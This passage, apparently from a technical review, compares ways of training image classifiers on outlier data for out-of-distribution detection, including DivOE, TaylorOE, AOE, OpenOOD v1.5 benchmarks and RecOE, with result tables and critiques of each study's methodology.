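Adding more classes barely helped. In the main experiments, the same score was 59.2% without outlier exposure and 90.5% with web photographs, so ten classes gave most of the benefit.

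Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the variety of the outliers matters as well as their number. The experiment does not fully separate the two, because each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so using more classes also meant using more images. But the number of images alone does not seem to be what limits detection. Cutting the web photographs to 50,000 made almost no difference, while the CIFAR-10 training set, which also has 50,000 images, hardly helped as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. CIFAR-10's ten classes may be too few to represent everything outside the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

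Training outliers from different sources can work about equally well. For the film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia sentences with texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, raised AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

When a collection lacks variety, one can try to stretch it. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, sorted outliers into five groups by variety and found that exposure worked best with the most varied group. Their method, DivOE, leaves some of the outliers in each batch as they are and alters the rest in several steps:

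$$x\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x+a\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{out}}(f(x))\big)\Big).$$

Each step changes every pixel by $a$ in the direction that raises the outlier loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. ACET runs the same search on noise images instead of real outliers. Zhu and colleagues report that this method accepts a smaller share of outliers, on average, than the methods they compared it with.

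The term "extrapolation" overstates what DivOE does. A small change to each pixel in an image of a chair can make the network classify it as a cat, but it does not turn the chair into an unfamiliar animal. DivOE probably helps mainly by moving known outliers closer to the decision boundary, and Zhu and colleagues' theoretical argument is also about closeness.

### How close they should be to normal data

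Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generated outliers that look like the training images but belong to none of the classes. They trained a GAN with two extra terms. One rewards visual similarity to training images. The other rewards disagreement among an ensemble of classifiers, measured as

$$H\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t),$$

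where $p_t$ is the output of classifier $t$ and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. If one of two classifiers is certain that an image shows a cat and the other is certain that it shows a dog, the disagreement is 0.69. If both give cat and dog equal probability, it is zero. The measure therefore favours images that the classifiers have not learned to handle over images that are merely ambiguous. The results contain patches of familiar objects in a jumbled order.

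Mukhoti and colleagues then exposed CIFAR-100 classifiers to these images, to CIFAR-10 or to house numbers, and tested them on Tiny ImageNet, which none of the classifiers had seen.

| Training outliers | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52% | 81.84% |
| House numbers | 80.02% | 82.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.11% | 82.98% |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.40% | 85.63% |

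The closest outliers worked best on both networks. They also helped with distant test outliers, raising the ResNet-50's AUROC on house numbers from 80.97% to 87.02%, compared with 82.97% after exposure to CIFAR-10. Closeness may not be the only reason, because the generated images are probably also more varied. They derive from a hundred classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten and the house numbers show ten digits. CIFAR-10 also helped a little more here than Hendrycks and colleagues had found.

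Training on close outliers can also make detection worse. Giving more weight to the hardest outliers made Hendrycks and colleagues' detector slightly worse on noise, as discussed in the section on simple distributions. Training outliers also don't always need to be close to the test outliers. In a preliminary experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a classifier of handwritten digits to web photographs, and AUPR rose from 94.2% to 97.0%. A mixture of near and distant outliers looks safer than either alone, although neither study tested a mixture directly.

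### Normal images hidden among the outliers

A method that selects outliers close to normal data may also select normal data. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured the harm this causes by putting half of the CIFAR training images in the outlier pool and varying their share of each batch.

The uniform-label loss is especially vulnerable to such images. If a trained ten-class network gives a normal image a probability of $10^{-7}$ for each of nine classes, the image's outlier loss is 14.5. An outlier with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 for two classes and 0.025 for each of the others has a loss of only 3.1. A hidden normal image therefore affects training more than a real outlier does.

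Fukuda and Aizawa's remedy, TaylorOE, uses the series

$$-\log p=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

and stops after $t$ terms. (The paper prints $n!$ in the denominator. That must be a misprint, because with factorials it would make practically no difference whether $t$ was 30 or 300, and the experiments found that it did.) Stopping early multiplies the push from a class with probability $p$ by $1-(1-p)^t$. With $t=30$ this factor is 0.53 for the outlier's probabilities of 0.025 and 0.000003 for the normal image's probabilities of $10^{-7}$. The network learns from the outlier and almost ignores the normal image.

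The table shows the average share of test outliers accepted. Without any exposure it was 33.35% for CIFAR-10 and 74.67% for CIFAR-100.

| Normal images in the pool | CIFAR-10, plain exposure | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, plain exposure | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.31% | 4.28% | 50.14% | 41.48% |
| 10% | 4.57% | 4.46% | 50.54% | 42.08% |
| 50% | 6.63% | 5.22% | 57.78% | 42.83% |
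| 95% | 28.06% | 11.38% | 82.28% | 61.29% |

Plain exposure works almost as well with 10% contamination as with none. Few collections are likely to be more contaminated than that before someone picks out the hardest images. At 95% contamination, exposure is worse than no exposure for CIFAR-100, but TaylorOE still gives a clear improvement.

TaylorOE also helps CIFAR-100 when the pool is clean, so the hidden images cannot be the only reason it helps. A gentler loss may suit a classifier with many classes.

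A weakness of the method is that it ignores any image about which the network is extremely confident, including the outliers that most need correcting, such as a moose that the network classifies as a car with near certainty. Fukuda and Aizawa suspect this is why TaylorOE combines poorly with DivOE, which deliberately creates such outliers. When half the pool was normal images, adding DivOE to TaylorOE raised the share accepted for CIFAR-100 from 45.48% to 47.64%. The best value of $t$ also depends on the number of classes and on the contamination, which a user may not know.

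### Whether every outlier should get the same label

Wan and colleagues argue that uniform labels erase resemblances, such as that between a school bus and a truck, and that this over-softening narrows the gap between normal data and outliers. Their method, AOE, divides the network's logits for each outlier by a temperature $T$ and uses the resulting probabilities as the label:

$$q_T=\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x')/T\big).$$

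Suppose the logits for the school bus are 4 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat. The network's probabilities are then 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With $T=4$, the label becomes 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, whereas outlier exposure would assign a third to each class. Training moves the prediction towards this label, and a second loss moves the label itself towards uniform. The program learns $T$ together with the network or in alternating steps, and keeps $T$ between 1 and 10.

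AOE labels each outlier with a softened copy of the model's current prediction, so the label becomes flatter as the prediction does. The two losses on outliers both reach their minimum only when the prediction is uniform, which is also the goal of ordinary outlier exposure. AOE therefore mainly changes how strongly training pushes the prediction toward uniform. The supporting theory is weaker than the paper suggests, because it gives an upper limit on the gap between normal data and outliers, and raising that limit does not guarantee a wider gap.

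Training on outliers still improved measured detection. Wan and colleagues used other classes from Tiny ImageNet as training outliers for the CIFAR datasets, and the remaining 800 ImageNet classes for ImageNet-200. The table shows the share of test outliers accepted. AOE learns $T$ jointly.

| Normal data, test outliers | No exposure | Plain exposure | DAL | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.17% | 19.84% | 20.91% | 17.44% |
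| CIFAR-10, far | 31.72% | 13.13% | 21.40% | 10.62% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.80% | 30.73% | 35.28% | 30.09% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.70% | 54.82% | 47.33% | 46.12% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.82% | 52.55% | 51.85% | 50.83% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.43% | 35.18% | 35.76% | 33.08% |

Plain exposure makes almost no difference on far outliers for ImageNet-200. AOE improves on plain exposure in every row, by 0.6 to 8.7 points. The largest gain is on far outliers for CIFAR-100, where both methods have standard deviations of more than two points. DAL loses most of its earlier lead and is worse than plain exposure in four of the six rows, in a comparison that uses a different network and outlier pool from those of Wang and colleagues.

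It is less clear that class relations explain AOE's gains. Wan and colleagues also tried random soft labels, which presumably contain no information about which class an outlier resembles. For far outliers on CIFAR-100, these labels gave a result of 50.19%, achieving about half of AOE's improvement over plain exposure, though the result varied by more than four points between runs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using any labels that are not strictly uniform.

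### Shortcuts, backgrounds and changes of style

A network can also learn to separate the training outliers from normal data using a cue unrelated to the objects. The resizing traces that Doorenbos and colleagues found are the clearest example. *GAFD-CC* (2025) argues generally that exposure biases a model towards the outlier types it has seen, but does not measure the effect.

There is little evidence on backgrounds. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that remedies aimed at one misleading feature, such as the background, may not work in scenes with several, but it also gives no measurement. In Regmi's more informative experiments, exposure greatly improved detection when the test outliers shared their backgrounds with the known birds, but made it worse on portraits. The effect of exposure on misleading features therefore seems to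 depend on the dataset, and two datasets are too few to show how.

There is better evidence on normal inputs that change in style, such as a familiar object in an unfamiliar kind of picture. Li and colleagues found that exposure lowered a ResNet-18's classification accuracy on such inputs by more than 10%. They attribute this to training the network to be uncertain about a very large set of inputs. If the pool contains drawings, the network may learn to assign equal class probabilities to images with drawn lines, and its label for a drawing of a dog is then almost arbitrary.

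The usual tests do not reveal this damage because their normal images keep the style of the training data. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, plain outlier exposure reduced ordinary accuracy by only about half a percentage point. A user could keep the original classifier for naming objects and use a copy trained with outlier exposure only to flag outliers, but that copy might still flag many familiar objects that appear in a new style.

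### Where experiments have shown transfer

Li and colleagues found that exposure improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Yet exposure to photographs helped Hendrycks and colleagues' digit classifier. The results are compatible because a digit classifier that has learned what distinguishes digits from everything in the pool can reject photographs and much else, whereas a photograph classifier exposed to more photographs learns finer distinctions that may not apply to digits.

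The table from Wan and colleagues fits this reading. For CIFAR-10, exposure cut the share of accepted outliers by more than half on both near and far tests. For CIFAR-100, it reduced that share by 24 percentage points on the near tests but only 4 on the far tests. One of the near tests comes from Tiny ImageNet, as do the training outliers. On ImageNet-200, exposure to the other 800 classes raised AUROC on near outliers from 83.34% to 84.51% but lowered it on far outliers from 90.13% to 88.21%.

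The evidence for transfer is therefore strongest when the classifier has a few fairly narrow classes, the training outliers include at least a few dozen kinds of real object, the test outliers are other photographs, and the normal inputs keep the style they had in training. When the classifier has a hundred or more varied classes, transfer depends much more on whether the training and test outliers come from similar sources.

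## Which outlier source does best when the rest of the training is held equal

Papers that introduce a new kind of training outlier nearly always report that it beats the others. They usually also introduce a new loss, score or training schedule, so the outliers may account for only part of the improvement. The ideal experiment would change only the outliers and keep the network, loss and tests the same. None of the comparisons below does this for all four sources. Bitterwolf and colleagues keep the outliers the same and vary the loss, while Zhang and colleagues train many methods with the same recipe but use each method's own loss.

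### One outlier collection, several losses

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared several ways of training on outliers, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the normal data and OpenImages photographs as the outliers. The methods included outlier exposure with uniform labels, a background class, and a discriminator, which is an extra output trained only to tell whether an image is normal. These three used the same 40-layer network, image augmentation and schedule, with two outliers for every normal image. For the energy loss, they fine-tuned a finished classifier for ten epochs, so its training is less closely matched to the others. No method had access to the test outliers for training or tuning.

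Two further settings replaced OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images, and a fifth used a reduced version of ImageNet with the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers. Over the five settings, the plain classifier accepted 60.8% of test outliers on average. Outlier exposure, a background class and a discriminator each lowered that average to between 18.4% and 19.6% (the energy loss was not averaged). The differences among these three methods are very small compared with their gains of more than 41 points over the plain classifier, which suggests that any sensible loss will work about equally well.

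The individual test sets complicate that conclusion. These are the shares of outliers accepted with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and OpenImages as the training outliers:

| Test outliers | Plain classifier | Outlier exposure | Energy loss | Background class | Discriminator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 17.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
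| Smooth noise | 65.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Portraits (CelebA) | 76.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 47.9% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 54.0% | 44.6% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 65.6% | 55.2% | 77.5% |

(The background-class column uses the highest probability among the known classes as the score.)

The first five rows account for 93% of exposure's total improvement. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, exposure improves the result by only six points. When CIFAR-100 is the normal data, exposure doesn't help on the web photographs (77.4% before and after) and makes the near-OOD result worse, raising the share of CIFAR-10 images accepted from 80.6% to 84.6%.

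The choice of loss and score also matters much more than the averages suggest. On the near-OOD test in the table, exposure beats the discriminator by 23 points, and the energy loss does worse than training without outliers. Exposure does better on near outliers because its score also reflects doubt about the class. The discriminator does better on house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it accepted 10.8% of them as normal, while exposure accepted 47.4%. The averages are similar because these differences largely cancel.

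Training a discriminator on outliers also affects the network's ordinary class outputs. These outputs never receive an outlier loss, but they share every earlier layer with the discriminator. On CIFAR-10, the class outputs alone accepted 29.3% of outliers, compared with 53.0% for a plain classifier. The outliers had evidently changed the shared features, which virtual outliers inserted at the last layer cannot do directly. CIFAR-100 showed no such benefit. The class outputs still accepted about 67% of outliers on average, and their acceptance of uniform noise rose from 22.6% to 97.7%.

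### Forty methods under one recipe

OpenOOD v1.5 covers 40 methods and comes closer to comparing outlier sources. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with three runs per method, and used the original settings where a method needed special ones. For CIFAR, the real outliers came from the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet, excluding 203 related to CIFAR classes. For ImageNet-200, they came from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K.

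Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC:

| Method | Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% |
| Energy score | None | 87.6% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 82.5% / 90.9% |
| VOS | Virtual | 87.7% / 90.8% | 80.9% / 81.3% | 82.5% / 91.0% |
| OpenGAN | Features made by a GAN | 53.7% / 54.6% | 66.0% / 67.9% | 59.8% / 73.2% |
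| Outlier exposure | Real images | 94.8% / 96.0% | 88.3% / 81.4% | 84.8% / 89.0% |

VOS performs almost the same as the energy score without training outliers. Five of the six differences are below 0.4 points, and the largest, on far outliers for CIFAR-100, is 1.6. Du and colleagues reported a gain of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 with a different network and different tests. The benchmark covers only whole-image classification, so the larger gains of VOS in object detection may still hold. For classifiers, the benchmark is the best evidence available on VOS, and it suggests that virtual outliers from a fitted Gaussian add very little.

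NPOS samples synthetic outliers around the rarest features. On ImageNet-200 it scored 94.5% on far outliers, the best result among the main methods, but only 79.4% on near ones, below the plain softmax score. CIDER, which uses a similar tightening loss but no outliers, scored 90.7% on far outliers and 80.6% on near ones. Training on synthetic outliers may therefore improve detection of far outliers and slightly worsen detection of near ones, though CIDER's results varied by about 1.7 points between runs.

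OpenGAN trains a GAN on the classifier's features and uses the GAN's discriminator as the detector. On CIFAR-10 it barely beat chance, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points on far outliers. Because the method dates from 2021, its results are weak evidence about newer generators. The benchmark includes no method trained on diffusion images or uniform noise.

Outlier exposure has the highest near-OOD score on all three datasets, but several methods that don't use outliers in training beat it on far outliers. LogitNorm, which trains with logits scaled to a fixed length, reached 96.7% on CIFAR-10, and G-ODIN, which splits the confidence into two learned parts, reached 85.7% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure did worse than the plain softmax score on far outliers, while ASH, which only trims the activations of a trained network, reached 93.9%.

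More elaborate ways of training on real outliers did not help. MCD trains several classification heads to give different outputs on outliers, and UDG searches for outliers in a mixed, unlabelled pool. On CIFAR-10, MCD had a near-OOD score of 91.0%, UDG 89.9% and MixOE 88.7%, all well below the score for plain exposure. UDG also cut classification accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%.

A classifier can get some of the benefit of outlier exposure without training on any outliers. With the softmax score, a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet-200 images and blends of them (RegMixup) scored 84.1% on near outliers, a gain about half as large as the one from outlier exposure. Its score on far outliers also rose, to 90.8%.

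Zhang and colleagues left outlier exposure out of their ImageNet-1K tests because they could not easily find training outliers that do not overlap with the test sets, and because no relevant method had been successful on that dataset. They also left out VOS and NPOS because they lacked the computing power to run them. The best near-OOD result, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains on distorted copies of normal images.

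The online leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), is still at version 1.5, and its latest news item dates from June 2023. The planned second version would add object detection, segmentation and language. Researchers still use version 1.5. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) tests on it and on two newer collections, OpenMIBOOD for medical images and ICONIC-444. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its outliers from ImageNet-1K's own validation set.

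### Two comparisons from 2026

Shen and colleagues tested outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K, with outliers from ImageNet-21K. They kept the outlier pool fixed and varied how each method used it. The table shows the average share of test outliers that each method accepted.

| Method | What it changes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | (Reference) | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| Energy loss | Loss on the outputs | 18.2% | 66.9% |
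| POEM | Selects outliers near the boundary | 17.8% | 67.8% |
| MixOE | Blends outliers with normal images | 13.6% | 70.1% |
| DivOE | Perturbs outliers | 11.7% | 60.1% |
| GReg | Penalises the gradient of the score | 12.7% | 64.1% |
| PFS | Separates features by the directions of the classifier's weights | 9.0% | 60.2% |
| VPC | Arranges features around fixed reference points | 15.1% | 56.5% |
| RecOE | Fits separate subspaces to normal and outlier features | 4.4% | 36.3% |

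POEM, MixOE and DivOE change which outliers are used or what they look like, and the best of them gains about two points over plain outlier exposure. The large gains come from RecOE, which changes how the network arranges its features. When every method uses the same outlier pool, refining the outliers therefore seems to matter less than how the network represents them.

Two details weaken the evidence in the CIFAR-10 column. Shen and colleagues copied the first five rows from the DivOE paper rather than running those methods. The average also includes resized LSUN scenes, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from their benchmark because resizing left obvious traces. Plain exposure accepted none of these images. About four fifths of RecOE's lead over plain exposure comes from one test set, Places365, where plain exposure accepted 44.9% of the images and RecOE accepted 8.3%.

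On ImageNet-1K, Shen and colleagues tested a variant of RecOE that freezes the network and fits only the two subspaces, which shows more clearly what the outliers contribute. This variant accepted 46.8% of outliers, compared with 49.5% for the recent Mahalanobis score, which uses no outliers. Their AUROCs were nearly the same (88.18% and 88.14%), as was their classification accuracy, so they probably ran on the same weights. The outliers helped very little until the network could adapt to them. Some of the improvement after that may come from better classification, since accuracy rose from 68.7% to 75.7%.

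The split between near and far outliers resembles the one in OpenOOD. RecOE had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis score on near outliers (88.5% against 81.5%) but a slightly lower one on far outliers (93.6% against 94.8%).

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* makes the comparison on apple leaves. Its classifier starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet and learns from 8,527 photographs to distinguish healthy leaves and four diseases. The training outliers are only 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. The table gives AUROCs, with flowers as the near-OOD test.

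| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy loss | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| WOODS (unlabelled mixture of leaves and outliers) | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| Explicit outlier class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

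The explicit outlier class is nearly perfect. The study treats it as an upper bound rather than a competitor because it needs labelled outliers from the start. That is a weak reason, since outlier exposure and the energy loss trained on the same 1,600 images and also treated them as known outliers. The differences in training matter more. The network with the extra class started again from the ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate. The extra-class network also used yes-or-no outputs, which had already raised the flower score from 41.5% to 79.4% without outliers. Because of these differences, the table doesn't show how much the extra class itself contributed.

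The plain softmax baseline is doubtful too. Its AUROC on flowers is 0.415 in the table but 0.58 in the discussion of the results. The two numbers add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if one calculation had the score reversed. A different score, the distance to the five nearest training images in the same unexposed network, reached 0.81. Changing the score would therefore have achieved most of exposure's apparent gain on flowers without any outlier training.

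Still, the study shows that very little outside data can be enough when the normal classes are narrow, since almost any photograph differs from a close-up of an apple leaf. The study doesn't include an unfamiliar leaf disease, which would be a much harder test.

### The sources side by side

Each cell below gives the figure without training outliers, then the figure with them. The baseline is the softmax score for outlier exposure and noise, the energy score for VOS and diffusion images, CIDER for NPOS, and the Mahalanobis score for RecOE. Only the two figures within a cell are comparable. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for FPR95.

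| Outliers | Data needed | Comparison | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, exposure | Large collection without normal or test classes | Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet-200, AUROC | 83.3% → 84.8% | 90.1% → 89.0% | 0.6 points of accuracy |
| Real images, exposure | Nine million photographs | Bitterwolf and colleagues, CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 60.4% → 54.1% | 47.9% → 9.6% (house numbers) | Three times as many images per training step |
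| Real images, exposure | 1,600 images | *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, apple leaves, AUROC | 41.5% → 82.6% | 48.2% → 87.3% (cars) | Careful choice of learning rate |
| Real images, RecOE | ImageNet-21K | Shen and colleagues, ImageNet-1K, AUROC | 81.5% → 88.5% | 94.8% → 93.6% | About five hours on two desktop GPUs |
| Virtual, VOS | Normal data only | Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet-200, AUROC | 82.5% → 82.5% | 90.9% → 91.0% | Beyond their means on ImageNet-1K |
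| Virtual, NPOS | Normal data only | Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet-200, AUROC | 80.6% → 79.4% | 90.7% → 94.5% | Beyond their means on ImageNet-1K |
| Blurred noise, ACET | Normal data only | Hein and colleagues, CIFAR-10, AUROC | 85.6% → 85.2% | 85.0% → 98.1% (house numbers) | A 40-step search for each noise image |
| Diffusion images, Dream-OOD | Normal data and a pretrained image generator | Du and colleagues, 100 ImageNet classes, AUROC | No matched figure | 89.5% → 92.0% | 1,000 generated images per class |

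### What tilts the comparisons

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that outlier exposure made near-OOD detection worse for CIFAR-100, while in OpenOOD it improved AUROC by eight points. The test sets probably explain most of the disagreement. OpenOOD's near-OOD figure averages CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and its training outliers are other ImageNet classes, which are very similar to Tiny ImageNet. If exposure left the AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 80%, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet would have to be about 97% to give the average of 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that real outliers help mainly when the test outliers are similar to them. They keep the training outlier classes separate from the test classes, so a detector can't memorise the test classes during training, but both sets still come from ImageNet.

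The ImageNet-1K results of Shen and colleagues show the same effect on a larger scale. RecOE accepted 7.9% of the plant photographs in iNaturalist, while the Mahalanobis score accepted 50.2%. On textures, RecOE accepted 55.1% and the Mahalanobis score 5.7%. The outlier source, ImageNet-21K, includes many kinds of plants but is a collection of objects rather than surfaces. Shen and colleagues do not discuss whether its classes overlap with the test outliers, the problem that kept exposure out of OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K tests. They also tried a different source, using 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE then accepted 63.6% of test outliers and plain exposure 69.2%, which cut RecOE's lead from more than 25 points to under six. On AUROC, RecOE went from leading to trailing by five points (80.8% against 85.8%).

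Tuning is a less visible problem. Some older methods were tuned on the test outliers, which Zhang and colleagues call erroneous because it makes results too optimistic. OpenOOD provides separate validation outliers with different classes, but they come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test images. A method could therefore still be tuned to the look of a collection. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* repeats the search for settings on every benchmark, since most methods were developed on natural photographs. This is fair to the methods, but a user who does not know what outliers to expect cannot do the same.

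Many published gaps are also too small to support a ranking. In OpenOOD, exposure and VOS differ by 0.1 points on far outliers for CIFAR-100, while the standard deviation for exposure is 1.5. Exposure's gain of 1.5 points on near outliers for ImageNet-200, however, is probably real, because it is about nine times its standard deviation over three runs. Bitterwolf and colleagues report no standard deviations for their five-setting averages, and the leaf results have none either. Another run could easily change how outlier exposure and a background class rank in those averages, though it would be unlikely to reverse a gap of 23 points on one test.

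Pretraining blurs the distinction between methods that train with outliers and those that don't. The leaf classifier started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains cars and flowers, so its baseline had already learned a good deal about the test outliers under other labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested two large pretrained networks on ImageNet-1K without using outliers in training. DINOv2, with a simple classifier on top, beat a supervised network of the same design on every outlier test. CLIP was much better on far outliers but not clearly different on near ones.

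A stronger starting point leaves less room for training outliers to help, but these tests don't measure how much less, because neither network was trained on outliers. *Position* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that fine-tuning a pretrained model with even a few outliers can improve detection. Meanwhile, benchmarks are moving on to the pretrained models themselves. *What Remains OOD?* (2026), for example, considers how different vision-language models recognise the same concepts, which a fixed pair of normal and outlier datasets does not measure.

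### Rankings that hold across studies

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure with uniform labels beat a plain classifier on both near and far outliers in all three studies that report the two separately, by Bitterwolf and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wan and colleagues. The first two used different outlier collections, networks and measures. This is the most secure result, though the size of the gain on near outliers varies enormously with the outlier collection. With the same OpenImages outliers, however, the energy loss and the discriminator did worse than the plain classifier on near outliers. In OpenOOD, LogitNorm beat outlier exposure on far outliers without training on any.

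On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure improves detection of near outliers and worsens detection of far ones. Zhang and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both measured AUROC changes of between one and two points in each direction. RecOE shows a similar pattern on ImageNet-1K when compared with the best score that uses no outliers. Someone who has hundreds of normal classes and expects mostly far outliers would probably do better with a good score on an ordinary classifier.

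Outlier exposure also beat VOS on near-OOD tests for all three datasets in OpenOOD, but VOS beat outlier exposure in Regmi's tests with types of aircraft and cars.

The ranking of losses changes from one test to another. The energy loss did worse than uniform labels on near outliers in Bitterwolf and colleagues' study and on average in Shen and colleagues' study, but clearly better on the apple leaves. Mining and blending also have no consistent advantage over plain exposure.

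These rankings cannot include uniform noise or diffusion images, because no study has compared either with real outliers under a shared protocol of this kind. The closest substitute is an experiment by Du and colleagues, who swapped the outliers in one object detector but did not test uniform noise in pixel space or a diffusion model.
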